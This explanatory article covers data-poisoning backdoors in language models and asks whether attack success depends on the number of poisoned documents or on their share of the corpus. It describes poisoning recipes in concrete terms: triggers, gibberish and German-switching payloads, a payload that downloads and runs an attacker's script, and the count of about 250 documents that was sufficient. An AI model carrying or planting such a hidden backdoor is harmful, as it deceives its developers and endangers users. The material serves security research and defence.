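# Poison count versus poisoning rate in language model training

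## Backdoors and the two ways to measure poisoned data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system in which the attacker adds or alters training data so that the model does something its developer never intended. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable to it because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

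An attacker can write only a very small part of that text. Researchers have measured that part both as a share of all the training data and as a number of documents, and the choice matters once models grow. If a developer trains the next model on a hundred times more clean data, meaning data the attacker did not write or alter, the attacker might have to plant a hundred times more text, or the same number of documents might work again.

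### How developers train a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks, and they average roughly four characters in English. The model's predictions are determined by numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Each adjustment is called a gradient step.

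Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a very large collection of mostly web text called the corpus. Many researchers size the corpus at about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Researchers call a model trained at this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model that made the rule known. Under the rule, the corpus grows in proportion to the model, from 12 billion tokens for 600 million parameters to 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters.

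A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. Post-training means all the stages after pretraining that turn the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). It usually starts with fine-tuning and may continue with training on people's preferences between answers, or practice on tasks that a program can check.

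An attacker can try to get poisoned text into the pretraining corpus by publishing a web page. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather it through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

### An example of a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular string or circumstance, called the trigger, is present. The behaviour is called the payload.

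Souly and colleagues deliberately chose a low-stakes example, with the word "SUDO" in angle brackets as the trigger and gibberish as the payload. According to Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the team started each poisoned document with the opening of an ordinary one, cut at a random point within its first 1,000 characters. They then added the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. One such document begins with a normal sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate, followed by the trigger and a jumble of words and symbols from many languages.

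If the attack works, the model continues a passage about plant cells sensibly, but produces gibberish when the trigger is added to the end of the passage. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because someone could put the trigger on a web page to make models useless whenever they read that page. It is also convenient to study because researchers can detect gibberish at any point in pretraining, whereas they can't detect a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests until the developer has taught the model to refuse them.

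Payloads can be much more harmful. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. A trigger can also be ordinary text. In one of the paper's settings, it is any file path that contains the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

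Some poisoning involves no trigger. In an attack known as belief manipulation, for example, an attacker might want a model to prefer one car maker to another in every conversation. Experiments on such attacks provide some evidence about quantities of poison but no direct evidence about backdoors.

### Count and rate

The poison count, *k*, is the number of poisoned documents in the training data. If the whole corpus has *n* documents, the poisoning rate by documents is *k*/*n*. Pretraining studies more often state the rate by tokens. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses a budget of 0.1%, which lets the attacker write one billion tokens in every trillion.

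Converting a count into a token rate takes two more quantities, the average length *L* of a poisoned document in tokens and the size *N* of the corpus in tokens:

token rate = (*k* × *L*) / *N*, and so *k* = (token rate × *N*) / *L*

Poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens. That is roughly double what the recipe suggests, perhaps because the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, breaks random strings into more pieces than ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues report that 250 documents are sufficient in this setting. Those documents hold about 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of a 12-billion-token corpus and 0.00016% of a 260-billion-token corpus.

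Conversely, 0.1% of 12 billion tokens is 12 million tokens, or about 7,100 documents of this length, and 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The table adds a corpus a hundred times the size of the smallest. Its last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to keep the share at 0.0035% for every corpus size.

| Corpus in tokens | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter | Token share of 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share | Documents in a 0.0035% share |
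|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 600 million | 0.0035% | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion | 13 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 | about 5,400 |
| 1.2 trillion | 60 billion | 0.000035% | about 714,000 | 25,000 |

The poisoning rate by documents equals the rate by tokens only when poisoned documents are as long as the average document in the corpus. Suppose the average document in the 12-billion-token corpus is 800 tokens long. The corpus then holds 15 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents make up 0.0017% of them, about half the token rate for the same attack.

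The gap can be wider across experiments. The smallest amount of poison that Hu and colleagues tried was 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish example, but they spread it over 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, ten times as many documents as in that example.

Researchers use both tokens and documents as units, sometimes within one paper. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) sets the amount of poison in its training runs as a share of tokens, but gives Wikipedia's share of the open pretraining corpus Dolma 3 as 0.067% of documents. Either unit is valid, but documents are probably closer to what an attacker finds difficult, which is getting a page into the corpus at all. As Anthropic notes, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could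 make that page longer.

Fine-tuning is simpler because researchers usually count both the poisoned data and the full dataset in examples (a question with its answer), so 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 are a rate of 1%. Researchers still differ in whether they use a count or a rate. Alexander Wan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), while the checklist that *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applied to the field has an entry only for the percentage of data poisoned.

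The poison count *k* is the number of distinct poisoned documents or examples in the dataset, and it does not include repeats during training. Two experiments with the same *k* can differ threefold in exposure to the poison if one makes a single pass over the dataset and the other makes three.

### Two predictions

The smallest poison count that gives a backdoor a chosen level of success is *k*\*. Each way of measuring poison corresponds to a different prediction about how *k*\* changes as the corpus grows.

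If an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, *k*\* grows in proportion to the corpus. Clean data dilutes the poison, so an attacker who needed 250 documents for 12 billion tokens needs about 5,400 for 260 billion and 25,000 for 1.2 trillion. Attacks then become less practical as models get larger, because the attacker has to get more text past the developer.

If the attack's success depends on the count, *k*\* stays at about 250 in all three cases. The developer's extra data then gives no protection, and may even help the attacker, because a larger corpus draws on more sources that strangers can write to.

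Intermediate cases are also possible. If *k*\* is proportional to *N* raised to a power *a*, then *a* = 1 gives the proportional prediction and *a* = 0 the fixed one. With *a* = 0.5, a corpus a hundred times larger would require ten times as many documents. The second prediction is therefore more carefully described as "near-constant", meaning that the required count changes little over the range of corpus sizes tested. The term does not mean that the count has been proved constant, or that it would stay the same far outside that range.

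Researchers need more than one corpus size to tell the predictions apart. Within a single corpus, the count and the rate rise and fall together, so finding that a 0.1% rate works and a 0.0001% rate does not is consistent with both predictions. Researchers have to fix the count while adding clean data, or fix the rate and test whether larger corpora make the attack stronger. Chinchilla-optimal training complicates this because model size grows with the corpus, and larger models may learn from fewer examples. A constant *k*\* could then mean that clean data does not dilute poison, or that it does and the larger model compensates. An attacker benefits in both cases, but the second explanation gives no reason to expect *k*\* to stay constant when only the data grows.

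### How researchers judge a backdoor

Most of the evidence is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the payload. Hu and colleagues, whose payload was a shell command, detected it by searching the output. In experiments where Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present, another language model graded each response as compliance or refusal.

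The measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts per prompt. Hu and colleagues mainly report a measure they call Pass@32, for which they sample 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if any of them contains the payload. If a model shows the payload on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%. They use this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair reason, but a Pass@32 figure is not comparable to a single-attempt ASR from another paper.

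A model that produced gibberish with or without the trigger would have a high ASR but no backdoor, so researchers also test prompts without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of these prompts on which the model behaves normally. For a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, Souly and colleagues measured it as the share of responses to trigger-free prompts that stayed in English. Clean accuracy doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct, so researchers run ordinary benchmarks separately to find out whether poisoning has damaged general ability.

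Near-trigger accuracy is a stricter check. Researchers give the model strings that resemble the trigger but differ from it, and count how often the model still behaves normally. Suppose a backdoor has 95% ASR, 99% clean accuracy and 60% near-trigger accuracy. It usually fires on the trigger and rarely on ordinary prompts, but it also fires on four in ten similar strings, so a tester might find it by accident. Attackers want all three numbers close to 100%.

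Gibberish needs a different instrument, because no single string marks it. Researchers use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of *T* tokens, where the model gave the *t*-th token the probability *p*ₜ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ )

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has high perplexity because random tokens are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to score each response, and counted it as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which corresponds roughly to an average token probability under 1%. The share of responses above that threshold is an ASR in the ordinary sense.

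Souly and colleagues instead report the rise in perplexity. They sampled continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and subtracted the average perplexity without the trigger from the average with it. They treat a rise above 50 as a successful attack, since by then the text is noticeably degraded. The ASR can't be calculated from the average rise. For example, the average rise is 200 if half the responses rise by 400 and the rest don't rise at all, or if every response rises by 200. If normal perplexity is about 20 and a response counts as a success when its perplexity exceeds 100, the ASR would be 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

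The poisoning literature also uses perplexity to measure general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares a poisoned model with a matched clean one on ordinary held-out text that contains no trigger, and measures the relative increase in perplexity. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 20.4, the increase is 2%. Someone planting a backdoor wants this increase to be as close to zero as possible, but wants a large increase after the trigger.

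## The case for measuring poisoning as a share of the data

Before October 2025, researchers often described backdoor attacks by their poisoning rate, and some still do. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, calls it "common sense" that a higher rate can give a higher attack success rate. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a paper about choosing which examples to poison, defines the attacker's budget as the poisoning rate multiplied by the size of the dataset, so the budget grows with the dataset.

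### The dilution argument

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the tokens in the corpus. If poisoned text makes up a share ε of the tokens, the average has two parts:

average loss = (1 − ε) × (average loss on clean data) + ε × (average loss on poisoned data)

A smaller ε gives the poison less weight in the average loss. Suppose that learning a backdoor lowers the loss on each poisoned token by 5, but raises the loss on each clean token by 0.0001 because the backdoor takes up some of the model's capacity. Learning the backdoor then lowers the average loss only if ε is above about 0.002%. This threshold is 240,000 tokens in a corpus of 12 billion and 5.2 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion, so an attacker who planted 240,000 tokens in the larger corpus would fail.

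Dilution is easiest to see when the trigger also appears in clean data. Suppose a phrase is followed by ordinary text in 1,000 clean documents and by gibberish in 250 poisoned ones. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would produce gibberish after the phrase 20% of the time. If the clean corpus grew tenfold and used the phrase at the same rate, the figure would drop to 2.4%, and the attacker would need 2,500 poisoned documents to get back to 20%. In this case, the number of poisoned documents needed grows in exact proportion to the clean data. The same reasoning applies to an attack that uses no trigger and contradicts a fact stated all over the web.

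The argument is much weaker for an invented string that clean documents never contain. Adding clean documents doesn't change how often gibberish follows the string, so they could dilute the backdoor only indirectly, for example through the demand on capacity described above.

### What statistical theory proves

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied a simpler system than a language model, a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. Their attacker selects each training example with probability ρ, shifts its input by a fixed amount (the trigger) and gives it the label the attacker wants. So ρ is the poisoning rate by examples. The paper measures error as statistical risk, the average gap between the model's predictions and the best possible ones. Under certain conditions on the clean data and the trigger, the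 authors prove that

risk on triggered inputs ≤ *R*/ρ + *C* × (*H*/ρ)^α

Here *R* is the model's risk on the whole poisoned dataset, and *C* and α are constants that depend on the loss function, with α no greater than 1. *H* measures how far the trigger moves an input away from the clean data. For each class, we take the chance that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class centre, measured in the trigger's direction. *H* is the larger of the two values.

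The term *R*/ρ expresses a version of the dilution argument. Triggered inputs make up only a share ρ of the dataset, so a model can have a low average risk and still do badly on them. If *R* is 0.001 and ρ is 1%, the term equals 0.1. When ρ is 0.1%, it equals 1, which gives no guarantee if the loss can't exceed 1.

The term with *H* shows how an attacker can make up for a lower poisoning rate with a more distinctive trigger. Take clean data with a normal distribution, and set *C* and α to 1. With a trigger 12 standard deviations long, *H* is about 0.0027, so *H*/ρ is 0.27 at a rate of 1%. With a trigger 16 standard deviations long, *H* is about 0.00006, so *H*/ρ is about 0.06 even at a rate of 0.1%. A stronger trigger also worked better in the team's image experiments, where they poisoned 5% of the training images with a small square patch. When they raised the patch's pixel value from 1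 to 30, the model's accuracy in giving triggered images the attacker's label rose from 51% to 99% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated exactly how the trigger strength an attack needs depends on the poisoning rate in a very small model. If the model is linear, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate is proportional to the poisoning rate raised to the power −1/2, so an attacker who cuts the rate by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the power is −1/4, and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

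These results support the proportional prediction less strongly than they might seem to. The formula from Wang and colleagues gives an upper limit on how badly an attack can go, so a large value means that success isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't prove failure. The paper also gives a lower bound on the risk for triggered inputs, which includes the factor (1 − ρ) raised to a power of at least 1. With a power of 1, this factor is 0.99 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.999999 at 0.0001%. The lower bound therefore hardly changes over a range in which the proportional prediction implies a ten-thousandfold difference in poison.

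With *k* poisoned examples out of *n*, the term *R*/ρ becomes *nR*/*k*. For a fixed poison count, this term stays the same as the dataset grows if *R* falls in proportion to 1/*n*, and increases if *R* falls more slowly. The formula could therefore be consistent with either prediction, depending on how quickly the model learns from more data.

The paper's theorems about successful attacks keep ρ fixed as *n* grows. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed instead, ρ approaches zero. The paper leaves this case to future work and conjectures that the outcome depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm. Seddik and Seddik's calculation doesn't settle it either, because it assumes an unlimited supply of data, where a poison count has no meaning.

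*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for some simple models. However, in its general theorem for linear classifiers, the size of that example has to increase with the size of the dataset, so the attacker still has to compensate for extra clean data, with a stronger example instead of more examples. It's unclear what the equivalent would be for text, so an attacker can't use any of these formulas to work out how many web pages to write.

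### What an attacker can reach

The poisoning rate can also describe an attacker's access realistically. Suppose a contractor writes 1% of a developer's fine-tuning examples. If the developer orders ten times as many examples and divides the work the same way, the contractor writes ten times as many too. Someone who runs a large website may be in a similar position if crawlers collect more of its pages for each new corpus. Zhang and colleagues justified their poisoning rate of 0.1% by arguing that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to reach it.

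Low rates also help an attacker avoid attention. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the focus on rates of 5% or less to attackers' limited influence over the data and their need to avoid alerting the developer. If a developer reads 10,000 random documents from a corpus of 15 million that includes 250 poisoned ones, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is about 15%. If the same 250 documents are in a corpus of 1.5 billion, the chance is about 0.17%. The rate is the right measure for this kind of check, even if the count determines whether the backdoor works.

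But access only determines how much poison an attacker can supply, not how much the attack needs. If a contractor's output grows with the dataset and the required count stays the same, the attack becomes easier. Access also doesn't always grow with the dataset. A developer who enlarges a corpus by adding new websites reduces the share held by each existing one.

### Pretraining with a fixed share of poison

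In 2024, Zhang and colleagues carried out the leading pretraining study in this tradition. They trained models from scratch with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and inserted the poisoned documents at random positions.

The poisoned documents were written as conversations between a user and an assistant, using the formats of five existing models. The team later used a different format to turn their own models into assistants. This difference matters because an outside attacker wouldn't know the developer's format. In post-training, the team first fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

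The table shows what remained of each attack after both stages.

| Attack | Content of the poisoned conversations | Result after post-training, at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The assistant answers the trigger with random characters | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and normal behaviour without the trigger |
| Prompt extraction | The assistant answers the trigger by repeating the user's message | Larger models leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack, but the smallest model leaked slightly less |
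| Jailbreak | The assistant answers a harmful request that contains the trigger | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation (no trigger) | The assistant prefers a chosen product or states a false fact | Models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did |

Two of the three backdoors survived, but the jailbreak did not, although models often produced incoherent text when given its trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex behaviour, so the jailbreak may not fail in stronger models.

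The team then reduced the rate only for the gibberish attack, because pretraining is expensive. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, but the paper reports no clear success at 0.0001%, the lowest rate tested. The minimum rates for the other attacks are unknown.

These experiments can't separate the rate from the count, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. A rate of 0.001% was one million tokens for both the smallest model and the largest, so the results fit a fixed rate and a fixed count equally well. The difference matters when the amount of training data changes. The 100 billion tokens were about 5% of the dataset they came from. For a model trained on all of it, the estimate would be 20 million poisoned tokens if the rate matters and one million if the count does.

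In the study, larger models were easier to poison in the prompt extraction attack, while the other attacks showed no clear pattern with model size. But the clean data didn't grow in proportion to model size, as it does under the Chinchilla rule. The smallest model trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 14.

### Small counts in fine-tuning

Earlier fine-tuning attacks have the same problem, even when the researchers reported a count. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Alexander Wan's team fine-tuned T5 models, an older family of open language models, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. To make the models classify any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive, they added 20 to 400 poisoned examples. They then tested the models on 13 tasks that weren't in the training data.

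With 100 wrongly labelled poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger. Correctly labelled poisoned examples are harder for a human reviewer to notice, but they were less effective: the model misclassified 55.6% of these texts with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

The team summarised the result as a count of 100 examples, which sounds smaller than the equivalent share, about 2% of the training data. The team never varied the amount of clean data, so a reader can't tell whether an attacker would need 100 examples or 1,000 for a dataset ten times larger. Souly and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier post-training attacks in general.

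Another of the team's experiments shows that neither measure is sufficient by itself. They fine-tuned models on 756 tasks, keeping the poison count at 756 examples and the poisoning rate constant, but changed the number of tasks that contained the poison. When they poisoned only two tasks, the trigger lowered the model's average score by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a model without poison. When they poisoned 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points.

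### An experiment that separates count from rate

Researchers could separate the two measures by training a model of one size on three different datasets, using poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens as in the earlier examples:

| Corpus in tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate by tokens | Result if the rate decides | Result if the count decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | Backdoor works | Backdoor works |
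| 120 billion | 250 | 0.00035% | Backdoor is weaker or absent | Same as the first run |
| 120 billion | 2,500 | 0.0035% | Same as the first run | Same or stronger |

A test of whether poison count or poisoning rate matters should start with only just enough poison for the backdoor to work. In the gibberish experiments of Zhang and colleagues, cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% made almost no difference. If researchers started from such a high rate and added ten times more clean data, the attack might still succeed even if the rate were the correct measure.

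Researchers should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because results near the threshold vary. Wan's team saw this variation with their 11-billion-parameter model, and averaging several runs of a smaller model gave a much steadier trend. After testing one model size, researchers can repeat the test with models that grow with the corpus, which is closer to what developers do.

To detect a result between the two predictions, researchers would also have to find the smallest number of poisoned documents that works for each corpus. If 250 documents were just enough for 12 billion tokens and 500 were just enough for 120 billion, the exponent *a* described earlier would be about 0.3.

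## The case for a fixed number of poisoned documents in pretraining

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published pretraining experiments in which they kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They concluded that researchers should measure a poisoning attack by its poison count, because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes with corpus size. Most of their evidence comes from models they trained from scratch with the gibberish backdoor. They checked the result by adding a different backdoor to an existing model partway through its training.

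### Training 72 models from scratch

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus. The largest model therefore trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smallest models on corpora half and twice the optimal size, to show the effect of changing the amount of clean data while model size stays the same.

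For each of the eight combinations of model and corpus, the team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every version three times with different random seeds, which gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models. The table shows 250 documents as a share of each corpus.

| Model size | Corpus in tokens | Token share of 250 documents | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 9 |
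| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 9 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% | 9 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% | 9 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 9 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% | 9 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 9 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 9 |

Three quarters of the models are of the two smallest sizes. The best-known result for models with 13 billion parameters comes from only three runs, each with 250 poisoned documents in the corpus.

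Souly and colleagues took the gibberish attack from Zhang and colleagues, who had found that it survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that rate is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. This number isn't exactly comparable with their 250 documents, because they measured the backdoor during pretraining, and surviving post-training is a harder test.

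### How many documents were enough

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. By the end of training, adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 on average, well above the success threshold of 50.

These results rule out the proportional prediction for the range the team tested. If 100 documents are too few for 12 billion tokens, and the number needed grows in proportion to the corpus, an attacker would need more than 2,100 documents for 260 billion tokens, but 250 were enough in the experiment.

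The team also measured the backdoor at regular intervals during training. Because the poisoned documents were at random positions, a model halfway through a run with 250 poisoned documents had trained on about 125 of them. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's published charts for the runs with 250 poisoned documents and a Chinchilla-optimal corpus.

| Model size | Training completed when perplexity began to rise | Poisoned documents seen by then | Rise in perplexity late in training |
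|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion and 13 billion | 55% to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared earlier in training. Perplexity began to rise in all four model sizes after 20% to 25% of the run, when the models had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. We would expect this if the number of poisoned documents seen determines when the backdoor appears.

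The 13-billion-parameter model reaches its 150th poisoned document after about 156 billion tokens in a run with 250 poisoned documents, and after about 78 billion tokens in a run with 500. The backdoor appears at nearly the same poison count in both runs, although the model trains on twice as much clean text between poisoned documents in the run with 250.

This pattern may also explain why 100 documents failed. Those runs ended at about the poison count where the backdoor was only starting to appear in the other runs. The team tested no counts between 100 and 250, so 250 is not a measured minimum. The smallest sufficient count could be 120 for one model and 240 for another.

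With 250 documents, the backdoor appeared last in the 600-million-parameter model, and the final rise in perplexity was about half as large as in the others. If dilution by clean data were all that mattered, this model should have been the easiest to poison, because it had the least clean data. With 500 documents, the gap disappeared. Perplexity rose by about 355 to 460 in all four models, and slightly more in the two smallest than in the two largest. So 250 documents were probably close to the minimum needed to poison the smallest model and comfortably above the minimum for the others.

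### A different backdoor in a half-trained model

Results from a backdoor that produces random gibberish might not apply to subtler behaviour, so the team also tried one that switches the model's output from English to German. They added it to Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies, from many points in its training. Each checkpoint includes everything needed to resume training from that point, so the team could run many tests without doing a full pretraining run each time.

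To make a poisoned example, the team took a 2,048-token passage, inserted the Latin-sounding trigger "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. This payload is easy to score because a program only has to identify the language of the output. The team also argued that a model's general ability has little effect on the score, which would not be true of a payload such as harmful advice.

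In the main test, the team resumed Pythia's pretraining from a checkpoint about halfway through, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches. Each batch held 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the model had trained on about 149 billion tokens by then. The team then mixed poisoned passages with clean ones at different rates and measured the attack success rate as training continued.

The team found that runs with very different poisoning rates had about the same attack success rate (ASR) after training on the same number of poisoned passages. A run with a lower rate trains on more clean passages before it reaches, say, its 1,000th poisoned one, so its ASR at that point would have been lower if the clean passages diluted the poison. The main exception was that runs with more poisoned passages in each batch needed more of them to reach the same ASR.

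The paper describes this test inconsistently. The methods section gives the length of the runs as 100 steps, with one batch per step, but the results section gives it as 300. The results section also reports poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, which don't match the settings in the methods section. There, a poisoned batch contained 10%, 25% or 50% poisoned passages, and the team inserted one at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Those settings give overall rates from 2% (10% in every fifth batch) to 50%.

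The difference affects how much poison the models trained on. Rates of 2% to 50% for 100 steps give about 2,000 to 51,000 poisoned passages, while rates of 0.1% to 5% for 300 steps give about 300 to 15,000. The main finding doesn't depend on which description is correct, because the team plotted the ASR against the number of poisoned passages seen. But readers can't tell from the text whether the rate varied 25-fold or 50-fold.

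This test is also limited in what it can show about corpus size, because all the runs started from the same checkpoint and 300 more batches add only 0.4% to the 71,000 that came before. It therefore varied the spacing between poisoned passages while the total amount of clean data stayed almost the same. The poison was much denser than an attacker could expect on the web. A rate of 0.1% puts one poisoned passage in every 2 million tokens, about 500 times denser than in the 13-billion-parameter run with 250 documents, which had one in every billion.

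### Poisoning after different amounts of clean data

In another test, the team varied the total amount of clean data. They took three Pythia checkpoints, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73 billion, 149 billion and 298 billion tokens), and trained each one on 10 batches that contained only poisoned passages. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, at the same low value for all three.

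The backdoor reached a high attack success rate after about four batches (4,096 passages) at each checkpoint, whether the model had trained on 73 billion tokens or on four times as many. When the team repeated the test with Pythia's original learning rates, the models needed roughly the same number of batches, although the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

The team also used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe their measurements. For the Pythia experiments, it found

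ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula fits the test only if β is the number of poisoned batches. On that reading, it gives an ASR of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. The team warned that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations available to the program, could produce a different formula, so this one is better treated as a summary of the measurements than as a law.

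The poison did little other damage to the model. Without the trigger, it continued to write in English. It sometimes switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger, but did so less often with further training on clean data. On eight standard benchmarks, one poisoned model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

This test avoids one weakness of the from-scratch runs. All three checkpoints have the same number of parameters, so model size can't explain why the attack kept working. However, all the clean data came before the poison, and the poisoned batches contained no clean passages. The result shows that a model with more prior training is no harder to poison. It doesn't show what happens when clean text is mixed with the poisoned documents, as it would be in a web corpus.

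The number of examples also differs from the 250 documents in the from-scratch runs by a factor of 16. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Four batches full of poison provide only four such steps, while 250 scattered documents can provide up to 250. The payload and model also differed, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation, but it does show that 250 is not a general figure for all backdoors, even within this paper.

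### Separating model size from corpus size

In the runs with Chinchilla-optimal corpora, the model and the corpus grew together, so a constant poison count could still hide dilution that larger models made up for. The following formula allows for both effects:

*k*\* = *C* × *N*^*b* / *S*^*c*

The smallest poison count that works can be modelled as *k*\* = *C* · *N*^*b* / *S*^*c*, where *N* is the size of the corpus in tokens, *S* is the number of parameters and *C* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures how strongly clean data dilutes the poison, and *c* measures how much a larger model helps the attacker. Under the Chinchilla rule, *N* is 20 times *S*, so *k*\* is proportional to *N*^(*b* − *c*). A constant *k*\* then shows only that *b* and *c* are about equal. They could both be 0 or both be 0.5.

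The two possibilities lead to different results when a developer trains a model on much more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Developers often do this with small models because they are cheap to run. The table assumes that poisoning a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens takes exactly 250 documents.

| Model size | Corpus in tokens | Documents needed if *b* = *c* = 0 | Documents needed if *b* = *c* = 0.5 |
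|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 26 trillion | 250 | 2,500 |
| 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 250 | 250 |

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models can learn from fewer examples, and they cite earlier work by Dillon Bowen and others that found larger models more vulnerable to poisoning. They write that model size may contribute to their own result if extra clean data weakens the poison at least slightly.

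Some other evidence suggests that model size matters. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens and found that their command backdoor worked more often in larger models. They measured this after post-training, though, and suspect that larger models are better at retaining a backdoor through that stage, which is different from learning it with less poison. Zhang and colleagues also used a single corpus size and saw a clear advantage for larger models in only one of their attacks. In the runs by Souly and colleagues, the smallest model's weak result with 250 documents is consistent with a *c* above 0, but the 2-billion-parameter model was poisoned sooner than the two larger ones, which is inconsistent with it.

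The best way to estimate *b* is to compare runs in which only the corpus changed. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents were too few in a corpus of 6 billion tokens, and 250 were enough in a corpus of 24 billion. If the number needed were proportional to corpus size, the larger corpus would have required more than 400, so the number grows less than proportionally even when the model stays the same size. But the effect of corpus size could still be substantial, since an increase from 100 to 250 documents over a fourfold increase in data corresponds to a *b* of about 0.66.

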